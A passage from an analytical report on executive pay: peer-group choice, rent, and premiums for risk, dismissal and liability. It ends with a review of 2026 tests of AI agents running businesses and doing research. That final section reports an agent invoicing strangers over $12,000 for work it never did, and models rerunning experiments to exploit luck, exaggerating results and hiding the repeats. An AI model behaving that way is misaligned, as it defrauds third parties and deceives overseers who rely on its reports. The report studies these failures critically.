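| Oil companies, 1992–2016 | 1.9% | $0.3 million |
| All industries, 1992–2014 | 3.0% | $0.5 million |
| Gabaix and Landier's equation, with no rent | 3.2% | $0.5 million |
| Oil companies, 1977–1994 | 3.5% | $0.6 million |

These amounts are pay for luck, and they would suggest rent only to the extent that pay rises more with good luck than it falls with bad luck. Suppose an equally large fall follows the 10% rise. If pay responds equally to both, as Daniel and colleagues found, the executive gains nothing over the two years. If the loss is 25% smaller than the gain, the executive gains $480,000 and then loses $360,000, for an average net gain of $60,000 a year. The oil-price results are more lopsided, with a gain of $320,000 and a loss of $96,000. The average net gain is then $112,000 a year,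 which is only 0.7% of the executive's pay. With swings of 30%, which are typical for oil prices, it would be about 2%.

The results also depend on how the analyst measures pay. All these estimates value shares on the day of the grant. If the industry rose by 10% after Company A granted its $12 million in shares, the shares would gain $1.2 million, more than any amount in the table, and they would lose as much if the industry fell by 10%. An analyst who counts what executives eventually receive will therefore find far more pay for luck, but much of it is the ordinary result of owning shares.

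### How a board can choose its comparators

Most boards justify pay by comparing it with pay at a peer group, a list of companies that supposedly compete for the same executives. Suppose Company A's committee starts with nine companies of about its size, whose chief executives earn $10, $11, $12, $13, $14, $15, $17, $19 and $21 million. It then removes the two lowest-paying companies and adds two much larger ones, worth $60 billion and $80 billion, which pay $20 million and $22 million.

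| Peer group | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| The original nine | $14 million | $17 million |
| After replacing two companies | $17 million | $20 million |

The committee can justify paying the same executive $20 million instead of $14 million for the same job by changing two companies in the peer group and aiming for the 75th percentile instead of the median.

An analyst can check for this by adjusting each peer's pay for size. Under the cube-root rule from Gabaix and Landier's equation, $20 million at a $60 billion company and $22 million at an $80 billion company are each equivalent to $13.9 million at Company A. After the adjustment, the median of the new list is back to $14 million.

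Since 2006, US companies have had to disclose the peer groups they use to set executive pay. Edmans and colleagues report that most choices look sensible, but that some companies pick highly paid peers. Researchers disagree about whether these peers pay unusually well for their size or are simply larger. Almost no company targets pay below its group's median, while more than 30% target pay above it. Even after disclosure began, some companies with large boards or overcommitted directors added high-paying peers and dropped low-paying ones between 2006 and 2009.

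A board might also choose highly paid peers because its chief executive is unusually good. Albuquerque, Franco and Verdi (2013) found that measures of talent explained the resulting pay better than measures of weak governance did. Fairness also makes rent harder to identify. In the British survey, directors said that pay at similar companies mattered more for a new chief executive's pay than the person's alternatives. Shareholders get nothing for the extra pay if the executive would have worked just as hard for less, but even a tough board might match the peers if an executive who felt underpaid would put in less effort.

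### Pay with and without a large outside shareholder

An investor who owns 5% of Company A has $1 billion at stake and good reason to question the chief executive's pay. Bebchuk and Fried cite a study by Cyert, Kang and Kumar (2002), which found that doubling the largest outside shareholder's stake was associated with 12–14% less non-salary pay. At Company A, that reduction would be $1.7–2.0 million. Bebchuk and Fried also report that pay is 20–40% higher when the chief executive chairs the board.

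These comparisons can mislead because companies with a large outside shareholder differ in other ways. For example, they may be simpler to run or less attractive to ambitious executives. State takeover laws provide a better test. Between 1985 and 1997, many US states made hostile takeovers harder, which gave executives more security whether or not their boards wanted it. Bertrand and Mullainathan (1999) compared companies in those states with companies elsewhere. Pay rose by about 5% at companies with no large shareholder and hardly at all at companies that had one.

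If Company A's pay includes a similar increase, that increase is about $0.8 million. The study is some of the best evidence that power raises pay, but it measures the effect of only one change in power. Executives may already have been extracting rent before the laws passed, and the study cannot measure how much.

Other evidence on governance is less clear. When US stock exchanges began to require more independent directors in the early 2000s, one study found that pay fell at the affected companies, but another found that two outliers explained nearly all of the fall. Private equity funds, which have a strong incentive to bargain hard, seem to pay executives about as much as similar public companies do, although the samples are small and unrepresentative. A large shareholder does not guarantee restraint on pay. Kaplan's *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States*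 found that the only three chief executives who earned more than $50 million in 2010 all worked at companies controlled by a large shareholder.

### Other people's pay rose too

Kaplan shows that high earners without power over boards kept up with chief executives. They should have fallen behind if such power had caused the rise in executive pay. Relative to the average income of the top 0.1% of US taxpayers, the pay of S&P 500 chief executives was about the same in 2010 as in 1994. Pay for top lawyers rose by roughly the same percentage as chief executives' pay, and pay for executives of private companies appears to have risen faster. The 25 highest-earning hedge fund managers regularly made more than all 500 chief executives combined.

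Kaplan concludes that competition for talent drove a meaningful part of the increase in executive pay. The link between pay and company size since 1980 supports this. Edmans and colleagues add that shareholders gained power during the decades when pay rose fastest, so growing rent extraction is an unlikely explanation.

Bebchuk and Fried's partial answer is that the rise in executive pay in the 1990s had causes other than growing executive power, including a stock market boom that gave boards an excuse for raises and made shareholders less likely to object. Executives could still have used the power they already had to get more than a tough board would have given them.

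Kaplan's comparison is also of little use for estimating how much of executive pay was rent to begin with, though it is strong evidence against rent as the main reason pay rose. If rent had been 10% of executive pay in both 1994 and 2010, executive pay would have kept up with lawyers' pay just as well. The link between pay and company size has the same limitation, because rent could also produce it.

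### Some boards pay less than they want to

Outrage can also lead boards to pay less than they think is best for shareholders. Edmans, Gosling and Jenter asked directors how much shareholder value they would sacrifice to avoid a controversy over the chief executive's pay. A third said none, 44% a small amount, 20% a moderate amount and 3% a large amount. Most of the pressure came from investors themselves, and 77% of directors said such constraints had forced them to offer lower pay.

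This evidence suggests that some pay is held down, so an analyst should not assume that every board error favors the executive. Of the directors who had to offer less, 42% said the chief executive was less motivated and 7% said the chief executive left, but 41% saw no harm. About three in ten of all the directors had therefore paid less under pressure and noticed no bad effects. They had little reason to invent this answer, since it implies that they had been willing to pay too much.

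A loyal board can be willing to overpay because it honestly overestimates how easily its chief executive could find another job, so willingness to overpay is not always rent extraction. The survey is also an imperfect guide to Company A, because American boards probably feel less pressure than British ones to hold pay down. British shareholders have a binding vote on pay policy every three years, while American votes are only advisory.

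### How much of the $2 million is rent?

The tests give different estimates of rent at Company A. Lopsided pay for luck would account for $0–0.1 million a year in an industry with 10% swings, the effect of the takeover laws for about $0.8 million, and the effect of a weaker outside shareholder for perhaps $2 million. These figures cannot be added, because the same weak board could be causing all three. They also exclude any rent that the tests do not measure. Researchers have not agreed on what percentage of executive pay is rent, so a forecaster should try several amounts, including zero, and see whether the forecast changes.

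Rent could be more than the $2 million gap, because the $14.0 million benchmark may itself include rent, or less, because the gap may have other causes. If the benchmark is about 14% too low, correcting it would eliminate the gap.

A common mistake is to predict pay from a few facts about the company and call whatever remains rent. An analyst can check for this by adding more information to the prediction, such as the company's debt, how complex its business is and the executive's record. If the supposed rent falls from $2 million to $0.5 million, most of the original estimate came from what the analyst had left out.

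## Estimating the part of pay that covers risk and responsibility

Company A's chief executive carries four burdens: uncertain pay, possible dismissal, legal liability and public blame. Researchers have estimated what companies pay for the first two. Applied to Company A, the estimates come to about $2.2 million a year for uncertain pay and $2.9 million for possible dismissal, although adding them may count the same risk twice. Legal liability and public blame have no comparable estimates. The nearest evidence is the pay of doctors and fund directors who lend their names to other people's work, often a few thousand dollars a year.

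### What a gamble is worth to the person taking it

Suppose Company A's chief executive receives $4 million in cash and $12 million in shares, and the shares are equally likely to rise or fall by half before the executive can sell them. Total pay will be either $22 million or $10 million, an average of $16 million. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that a particular person would consider as good as the gamble, and the risk premium is the average minus that amount.

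The premium depends on how much the person dislikes risk. Economists often measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for someone who cares only about average pay. Someone with a coefficient of 1 would be equally happy to keep their current pay or to take an even chance of doubling or halving it. Someone with a coefficient of 3 would give up 31% of their pay to avoid that gamble.

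| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Certainty equivalent of the package | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16.0 million | None |
| 1 | $14.8 million | $1.2 million |
| 3 | $12.9 million | $3.1 million |

These figures assume that the executive has no other money. Large savings would make the same gamble less frightening and the premium smaller.

### The premium for uncertain pay

Albuquerque, Albuquerque and colleagues (2023), in *How Large Is the Pay Premium From Executive Incentive Compensation?*, start from a standard model in which a company must offer at least enough to keep the executive from leaving:

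average pay = (a/2) × variance of pay + cost of effort + value of the best alternative

Here a measures dislike of risk in dollars, and the first term is the risk premium. In the example above, pay is always $6 million above or below its average, so the variance is 36 (in millions of dollars squared). For someone with a coefficient of 1, a is about 1/16, which gives a premium of $1.1 million, compared with $1.2 million from the exact calculation.

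To estimate the premium from real contracts, they used the following steps:

1. Collect the terms of each chief executive's bonus, shares and options, including the results that trigger each payment.
2. Simulate the company's results for the coming year 10,000 times, based on its own record.
3. Work out what the contract would pay each time, and how widely the payments vary.
4. Test whether actual pay rises when a company makes its package riskier.

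The main sample covers 939 annual packages at large US companies between 2006 and 2016. Pay was 13.5% higher when risk was one standard deviation higher. This is a large difference in risk, since the results imply that the variance of pay was about eleven times as large. At Company A, 13.5% of $16 million is $2.2 million. If the $16 million already includes the 13.5% increase, removing the increase would save $1.9 million.

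Other ways of measuring risk gave premiums of 11.6% and 7.4%, or $1.9 million and $1.2 million at Company A. All these figures compare a riskier package with a safer one, not with a fixed salary, so using them for Company A assumes that its package is about one standard deviation riskier than the one the board would otherwise have offered.

Companies that offer risky packages also tend to pay more for other reasons, so a simple comparison between companies overstates the link between risk and pay. Before adjusting for differences between companies, Albuquerque and colleagues found a link more than three times as strong as their final estimate.

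Some evidence suggests that the 13.5% is payment for risk. Earlier research had found female chief executives to be more cautious on average, and their pay rose about five times as steeply with risk as that of male chief executives. Pay rose less than half as steeply for overconfident chief executives as for others, and less steeply for those who already owned a lot of company stock. But the result for one other measure of caution, based on childhood experience of disasters, was the opposite of what payment for risk would produce.

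The premium is smaller than economists had assumed. It implies a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 1.1, while earlier studies of executive pay had used 2 or 3. Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that risk explains only a small part of the differences in pay. The directors and investors whom Edmans, Gosling and Jenter surveyed also said that risk had little effect on chief executives' pay.

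### The premium for possible dismissal

The risk of dismissal is harder to price because ability affects both pay and job security. A board may pay a weak chief executive less and also be quicker to dismiss that person, which would hide any premium for that risk. In *The Executive Turnover Risk Premium*, Peters and Wagner (2014) therefore used a source of risk outside the executive's control, the volatility of the industry. Boards dismiss more chief executives in industries where conditions change quickly, partly because the company may suddenly need different skills. They predicted the chance of dismissal from industry volatility, then tested whether chief executives with a higher predicted chance earned more. They adjusted for company size, recent performance, age and time in the job, among other things.

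Peters and Wagner found that each extra percentage point of dismissal risk raised risk-adjusted pay by about 7%. Risk-adjusted pay is what the package is worth to the executive after allowing for the uncertain value of shares and options. Company A's chief executive faces a 3% risk each year, so the calculation removes three increases of 7%:

$16 million ÷ 1.07³ = $13.1 million

The difference is $2.9 million, which is approximate because the $16 million is the grant-day value, not the risk-adjusted value. The result holds only if the two values always differ by the same percentage. In a 2012 version of the paper, Peters and Wagner used reported pay and found an increase of about 10% per point, which would make the premium at Company A $4.0 million. The calculation also extrapolates the relationship down to zero risk, although dismissal risk varies by only about 1.5 percentage points across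 the middle half of industries.

The 2012 version also contains a model of what the premium ought to be. An executive has ten years left before retirement and faces the same chance of dismissal every year. After a dismissal, the executive earns a fixed percentage less until retirement. Applied to Company A's 3% risk, the model gives the amount that the chief executive would give up each year for complete job security:

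| Pay lost after dismissal | Coefficient of 0 | Coefficient of 1 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.6 million |
| 50% | $1.1 million | $1.5 million | $2.6 million |
| 75% | $1.7 million | $2.9 million | $7.0 million |

Even an executive who doesn't mind risk wants extra pay for a job they might lose, because the chance of dismissal lowers their average earnings. How much a dismissed executive loses is uncertain. Peters and Wagner cite a study by Fee and Hadlock (2004), in which only a third of dismissed chief executives found jobs at other employers in the sample, typically at companies a tenth of the size. Peters and Wagner estimate that such a move would cut pay by 66–75%. That looks too high, because the relationship they use between company size and pay implies a cut of 50–60%. But an average loss of 75% is still plausible, because the other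 two-thirds found no new job in the sample.

With a loss of 75% and a coefficient of 1, the model gives the same $2.9 million as the pay data. The exact match is partly luck, but it suggests the estimate does not depend on executives being unusually fearful.

A dismissed executive's losses include damage to reputation. Of 639 dismissed chief executives in Peters and Wagner's data, only 11 became chief executive again at one of the roughly 1,500 companies covered, after an average of four years. Some of the others may have been poor managers or may have wanted to retire, so the figure does not measure the effect of disgrace. But it does mean that the dismissal premium probably already covers some public blame, so an analyst who adds a separate amount for blame could count it twice.

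### Why $2.2 million and $2.9 million may not make $5.1 million

Together, the two premiums would be $5.1 million, almost a third of the chief executive's pay. But a volatile industry makes both shares riskier and jobs less secure. If companies there pay more because their shares are risky, Peters and Wagner could have wrongly attributed that extra pay to the risk of dismissal. They tried to prevent this by adjusting pay for risk, but the adjustment may be imperfect. Dismissed executives may also forfeit shares they have not yet earned, which could affect both estimates.

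Evidence from Albuquerque and colleagues suggests the overlap is limited. When they added a measure of dismissal risk to their analysis, their estimate of the premium for uncertain pay barely changed. They suspect this is because boards dismiss only just under 3% of chief executives a year. A forecaster could use $2.9 million for complete overlap and $5.1 million for none.

Most of the pay for risk and responsibility is already in the $14.0 million benchmark for a company of Company A's size, because similar companies also pay for normal levels of risk. Only unusual risk can help explain why Company A pays $2 million more. If similar companies dismissed 2% of their chief executives each year instead of 3%, the extra percentage point of dismissal risk at Company A would raise its benchmark by 7%, to $15.0 million. Half of the gap would then be payment for risk, not rent extraction.

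### Who pays when shareholders sue

A company can protect its executives from lawsuits by paying their legal costs and sometimes the damages itself, which is called indemnification, or by buying insurance to cover them. If the company is incorporated in Delaware, its shareholders can also vote for a charter provision that removes some of the executives' liability.

*Closing Delaware's Liability Donut Hole* (2023), a law review comment, traces this provision to a 1985 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court held TransUnion's directors personally liable for a careless decision. Insurance premiums were already climbing and rose further. Many directors across the country resigned, and companies had trouble finding qualified replacements. In 1986 Delaware let companies shield directors from damages for carelessness, and in 2022 it extended the option to senior officers.

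The protection for officers has large gaps. It does not cover disloyalty, bad faith or deliberate lawbreaking. It also applies only when shareholders sue over harm to themselves, not when they bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. If Company A's chief executive carelessly gave shareholders wrong figures before a merger vote, the provision could prevent them from collecting damages from the executive. But if the executive carelessly approved closing the refrigerator plant and the company lost money, a derivative suit could still go ahead, and the executive would have to rely on insurance or indemnification.

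These protections make it unlikely that a chief executive who acts honestly will face a ruinous bill. Donelson, Tori and Yust note in *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* that independent directors very rarely pay anything themselves because insurance covers settlements. Officers are somewhat more exposed, and insurance cannot restore the time and reputation they lose in a lawsuit.

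The resignations after 1985 suggest that people want compensation for serious legal risk. They do not show how much, because Delaware removed much of the risk before companies had to find out what salary would bring directors back.

### A law that barely changed the risk

A better test would be to find a law that suddenly made lawsuits less likely and see whether pay fell. In more than twenty papers, researchers assumed that universal demand laws had this effect on lawsuits. These laws, which some US states adopted at different times, require shareholders to ask the board to act before they can bring a derivative suit.

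*The need to validate exogenous shocks* (Donelson, Kettell and colleagues, 2022) examined derivative suits against US public companies from 1996 to 2015 and found that the laws had no meaningful effect on the number of suits. It also found no evidence of an effect on executive pay. Toynbee, one of the researchers, explains that such suits were already rare in those states, and that shareholders could still sue if the board refused their demand. Some earlier results disappeared after small changes to the method, and some outcomes had begun to change before the laws passed.

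This does not show that executives accept liability for free. If each percentage point of lawsuit risk raised a chief executive's pay by $100,000, a law that cut the risk from 1.0% to 0.9% would lower pay by $10,000. No study could detect such a small change in a $16 million package. To measure the price of liability, researchers need a law that changes the risk by much more.

Donelson, Tori and Yust studied a Delaware ruling that raised the risk of lawsuits over what directors pay themselves. Directors' average pay fell. Shareholders could now challenge generous pay, so cutting it was a way to avoid being sued. The fall therefore doesn't show that people accept lower pay for more legal risk.

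### What a signature costs when someone else does the work

The price of responsibility might be easier to see in jobs that consist mostly of signing off on other people's work. In many US states, nurse practitioners, who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, must have an agreement with a doctor. A healthcare lawyer quoted in ThriveAP's *How Much Should NPs Expect to Pay a Collaborating Physician?* most often saw doctors receive $5,000 to $15,000 a year for such an agreement.

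Martin and Alexander (2019), in *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, surveyed 8,701 nurse practitioners and other advanced practice nurses in 29 states. One in five of those who had an agreement with a doctor said they or their employers paid a fee. Nurses who paid it themselves paid a median of $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, to maintain the agreement. Many of the doctors did some work in return. About half of the nurses with agreements spoke to the doctor in person at least once a month, and a little over half said the doctor reviewed medical records.

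Other arrangements require almost no work from the doctor. Vitaglione (2025) reported that one nurse in North Carolina paid $6,000 a year to a doctor who exchanged short monthly text messages with her. Another nurse paid an agency $1,150 a month for a 15-minute monthly conversation with a doctor, which works out to $4,600 an hour, including the agency's cut. *Exploring Collaborative Practice Agreements Between Nurse Practitioners And Physicians* (Ritter, 2019) found that 24% of nurse practitioners in Florida had agreements that did not require the doctor to collaborate in any particular way. Nurse practitioners with these agreements were more likely to pay the doctor.

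Much of the fee a doctor charges for a collaborative agreement with a nurse may be the price of a legal permission that is hard to get, and the doctor may not be accepting much legal liability. *In our state, advanced practice nurses must have a collaborative practice agreement* (2020), an official answer about Medicaid (the US public health insurance program), states that a doctor who personally supervises a service accepts professional responsibility and legal liability for it, but a collaborative agreement does not appear to require this for each service. Vitaglione reports that many large health systems forbid their doctors to work with outside nurses, so the doctors who are available can charge more.

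Professional fund directors are a closer comparison with executives because they have a legal duty to look after investors. Many hedge funds incorporate in places such as the Cayman Islands, where the law requires at least two directors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Bureau Recommends* (2011), summarizing a Financial Times investigation, reported fees of $5,000 to $30,000 a year per fund, and one director on 247 boards. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that director could spend about eight hours on each fund. Wilberforce Chambers, a group of English barristers, put the typical fee at $10,000 or less and the top of the market at about $40,000.

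Even $40,000 is only 0.25% of what Company A pays its chief executive. People will evidently accept formal responsibility for very little money if the work is light and the risk is low. But a chief executive can lose the whole job, whereas a supervising doctor who loses one agreement still has a medical practice, and a fund director who loses one seat may have a hundred more. These fees are therefore a poor estimate of what a chief executive should be paid for signing, although they make it hard to argue that signing alone justifies paying millions.

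### Pay as a bond

High pay can also give executives a reason to be careful with their responsibilities, because they have a lot to lose. A well-paid job can therefore work like a bond, a sum of money that someone forfeits if they break a promise.

Fund directors can offer this protection for a low fee because they rely on the same reputation at every fund they serve. If a director holds 100 seats that each pay $10,000 a year, a scandal at one fund could put the full $1 million of annual income at risk, even though that fund pays only $10,000 of it.

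Some evidence suggests that this works. *Hedge Fund Boards and the Market for Independent Directors* (Clifford, Ellis and Gerken, 2017) covers 5,126 offshore funds between 2009 and 2013. People with more than 20 seats held most of the directorships. Funds were less likely to hire directors who had served on the board of a failed fund, so these directors had something to lose. When a reputable independent director left, investors withdrew 4.7% of the fund's capital in that quarter. Funds with such directors were 83% less likely to commit fraud, but honest managers may be more willing to hire reputable directors, so the directors may not be the reason for the difference.

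A chief executive usually has only one such job, so the bond, meaning the pay the executive would lose if dismissed, has to come from that company. Suppose Company A's chief executive expects to stay five more years and, if dismissed, could earn $8 million a year elsewhere, which is $8 million less than Company A pays. Dismissal would then reduce the executive's pay by $40 million in total. Now suppose that approving large plans without checking them properly would save the executive effort worth $1 million but raise the chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points. The expected loss is 5% of $40 million, or $2 million, which is more than the effort saved, so the executive is better off checking the plans properly.

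If the job paid only $10 million a year, that is all the executive would have to lose. The expected loss from carelessness would be $500,000, which is less than the executive would gain from it. In this example, pay has to be at least $12 million to make care worthwhile.

Up to $4 million of annual pay above the executive's best alternative could therefore be worth paying. A board bargaining only for shareholders might choose to pay it, even though it would look just like rent extraction to an outsider.

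The argument supports deferring pay more than it supports raising it. If a dismissed executive forfeited $24 million in shares from earlier years, the expected loss from carelessness would be $1.2 million, even if the executive could earn as much elsewhere. The company would get the same care without paying an above-market salary, although the executive might want a larger premium for the added risk. The threat of losing shares also weakens as the executive gets richer. Someone who has already earned $100 million may care more about reputation than about losing $24 million.

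A bond can encourage an executive to be careful, but no realistic bond could cover the damage from a very bad decision. A 5% fall in Company A's value would cost shareholders $1 billion, 25 times the $40 million that the executive stands to lose.

### Severance and insurance hand the risk back

A bond works only if the executive loses it, and severance pay returns some of the money on dismissal. Peters and Wagner found that the median contract between 2006 and 2009 set severance at about half a year's pay, which would be $8 million at Company A. The executive would then lose $32 million instead of $40 million, and the expected loss from carelessness would fall from $2 million to $1.6 million. This is still more than the $1 million gained by not checking. Severance of $20 million would make the expected loss equal to the gain, and anything higher would make carelessness profitable.

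Insurance weakens the bond less because it pays legal bills but doesn't restore the job. But with insurance, the threat of a lawsuit gives the executive little extra reason to be careful, except where dishonesty is involved. In 1986, Delaware's lawyers left officers out of the original liability shield partly because they thought the threat of liability would encourage officers to bring important matters to the board.

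A loyal board may still want to give some protection, because an executive who fears ruin might hide bad news or turn down a risky project that would be good for shareholders. The law review comment similarly argues that shielding officers encourages sensible risks and helps companies recruit.

But boards should not pay for the same risk twice. Peters and Wagner's estimate of the dismissal premium was about the same whether or not they accounted for severance, so the $2.9 million is compatible with ordinary severance terms. If Company A promised its chief executive three years' pay on dismissal, or $48 million, the executive would be better off being dismissed than staying for the five years in the example. The executive would no longer bear the risk of dismissal, so the board would have no reason to pay another $2.9 million a year for it.

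## Measuring how much executive analysis AI can do and at what cost

AI can now write much of the analysis behind an executive decision for far less than staff or consultants charge, and most of the remaining cost is checking the work. In tests, AI does best on problems where results are scored clearly and quickly. It does much worse at running a business, stopping a plan that the data no longer support, and making decisions before the evidence that would settle them exists. A company can audit a particular executive's job task by task to see how these findings apply.

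### Auditing the chief executive's week

An audit starts with how executives spend their time. *How CEOs Manage Time* (Porter and Nohria, 2018) followed 27 chief executives of large companies for 13 weeks each, with assistants logging every quarter of an hour. They worked an average of 62.5 hours a week and spent 72% of that time in meetings. Bandiera and colleagues studied 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing companies in six countries and found that they spent about 70% of their time dealing with other people.

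The audit has four steps:

1. Record how the executive's time divides among activities over several months.
2. Mark each activity as analysis, judgment, persuasion or answering for results, and split it where it is a mixture.
3. For the analysis, ask whether someone could check an AI's output before the company commits money.
4. Test AI on past examples of the tasks that pass, and count the cost of checking.

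The table applies the first three steps to Company A. The shares of time come from Porter and Nohria and add up to 99% because of rounding. The split between analysis and the rest is an assumption.

| Activity | Share of time | Part that is analysis | The rest is mostly | Can someone check AI's analysis first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing departments and business units | 25% | Half | Judgment | Yes, against the accounts |
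| People and relationships | 25% | None | Persuasion | Does not apply |
| Strategy | 21% | A third | Judgment | The facts, but not the forecasts |
| Organization and culture | 16% | None | Persuasion and judgment | Does not apply |
| Acquisitions | 4% | Half | Judgment and answering for results | Debts and contracts, but not future savings |
| Operating plans | 4% | Three-quarters | Judgment | Mostly |
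| Professional development and crises | 4% | None | Answering for results | Does not apply |

On these assumptions, analysis takes 15 hours of the chief executive's week, or about a quarter. If only a quarter of the time in reviews is analysis, the total drops to 11 hours. Reviewing a few weeks of the calendar with the executive, including what each meeting was for, would narrow the range.

The last column matters because a company that cannot check AI's work has to trust it. When Company A considered closing its oldest refrigerator plant, staff could have compared an AI's estimate of the savings with wage bills and repair records. They could not have checked the one-in-five chance of losing a big customer until the company had made the move and spent the $160 million. Other work can be checked, but only slowly. If AI summarizes 400 supplier contracts, a lawyer could check a random 40 summaries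 against the contracts, but even if all 40 were right, about 7% of the rest could still be wrong.

The audit should also cover the finance and strategy staff who prepare the chief executive's papers, since they do far more analysis than the chief executive. At Company A, AI would probably change the papers the chief executive receives before it changed how the chief executive spends the day.

Exposure is the share of tasks that AI could do or help with, but it is often mistaken for the share of the job that AI could replace. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. Even if AI did all 15 hours of analysis at Company A, the chief executive would still have 47 hours of other work, and the analysis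 may be hard to separate from it. The analysis takes about a quarter of the chief executive's hours, but that doesn't mean it accounts for a quarter of the pay.

An audit of how much executive work AI can do needs test results, because a product's promise to do the whole job is not evidence that AI can do it. TechRadar's *It allows workers to experiment with the same logic* describes OpenExecutive, a free system for doing the work of a chief executive and other senior managers. Its developers reportedly built it after losing their own jobs in an "AI Transformation". The idea makes a fair point about whose jobs companies choose to automate, but it doesn't show that the system can do those managers' work.

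### AI agents that run a business

In the newest test, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), let three leading models start and run 15 online businesses with real money for 77 hours from November 30, 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each had $1,000, a bank account, a web browser and no human help, and that all 15 lost money.

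The ranking in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is hard to interpret because an agent that spent nothing would have come first. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took first place with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so these losses are weak evidence that AI lacks business sense.

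Even a short test can reveal bad conduct by AI agents. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven agents $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and spent about $2,800 on AI usage and $360 on other things. One agent billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices, but a company using such an agent would need someone to approve what it sends out, and that person's time would reduce the savings from using the agent.

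Simulations can cover longer periods. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had AI agents run an imaginary software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agents set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers. They had to infer how satisfied customers were and how much they would pay from sales data and social media posts. Only three models ever finished with more than $1 million, and none did so reliably. All of them did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules.

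The agents' analysis was often good. The strongest agents wrote software to forecast cancellations and future cash, but they struggled to turn the forecasts into a consistent strategy. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, built a larger customer base than Claude Fable 5 and then lost every customer partway through. If this pattern holds in real companies, AI could cheaply supply an executive with forecasts long before it could run the business.

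In a similar simulation three months later, some models beat the fixed rules. *CEO Arena* (2026) had eight models and a rule-based chief executive compete in 27 simulated markets. The rule-based executive never went bankrupt and came fourth, behind three models and ahead of five. The two simulations differ too much for the difference in results to be a clean measure of progress.

A human chief executive might also lose to the fixed rules, so AI's loss to them does not mean that it would lose to a human. The people who write a simulation know how its customers behave, which helps them write good rules, an advantage no real company has. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), which tests how models move money between parts of a company, leaves a comparison with business students or practicing executives to future work. It also warns that models tend toward conservative choices by default. At Company A,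 this might mean keeping the old plant open because closing it is a bigger change.

A profit in a simulation is also weak evidence of a profit in the real world. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running vending machines with an average of $15,515. Its successor then sold nothing to real people. The comparison is unfair because the real businesses had only 77 hours, but simulated customers cannot ignore a website the way real ones can.

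### Tests on professional work

Work assignments measure analysis more directly than starting a business does. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks like those its staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch had tested six models, including newer versions of both, and that still none met the standard it expects of an employee.

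A report that meets 65% of the requirements may have much more or much less than 65% of a finished report's value. An assistant can fix clumsy charts in an acquisition memo in an hour, but a memo that leaves out the target's pension debts could be worse than no memo. An audit should record which requirements the AI missed and how long a person took to find and fix the problems.

### What research choices can tell a business

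AI has come closest to showing judgment in research, where people have to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight AI research problems. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison much. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. For comparison, 24 human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same limits without AI advice.

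Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, which is roughly like reaching the expert's final result in 17 hours of chip time instead of 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems. An average attempt cost $282 with the AI and $9,123 with a human expert. Only a few of the 24 experts tried each problem, so the comparison does not show that the model would beat the best of all 24 on every problem.

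Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every 3 months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. A board buying analysis cares about both, but a better decision on a $160 million plant move is worth far more than a faster one. A forecaster who applied the three-month figure to business decisions would probably expect them to improve sooner than they will.

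These problems were also deliberately easy to score, which is another reason for caution. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human level to 0.54 times. The drop could be chance with so few problems, and 0.54 understates how the model compares because the human experts could see their scores. Still, trusting results from such easily scored problems is a serious error in an audit, because executives rarely have a quick and accurate score. Company A would need several years to learn whether an acquisition had worked, and even then it could not see what would have happened without it.

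The models also had trouble telling a real improvement from luck. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

In another test, models exploited luck to make their results look better. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. Each could use 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5's achieved none. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Both exaggerated their results in their reports, and Sol did not mention the repeats.

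The same thing could happen in a business memo. An AI system could value an acquisition target in 20 ways, do every calculation correctly, and present only the highest figure. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this, so a reviewer would have to ask for all 20 valuations.

Neither test covers the choice of which problem to work on, which may be an executive's most valuable choice. Anthropic came closer with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposed AI safety studies. The task is to pick the study in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so even experts often differ about which study is better. A model's score measures only its agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which study would turn out better.

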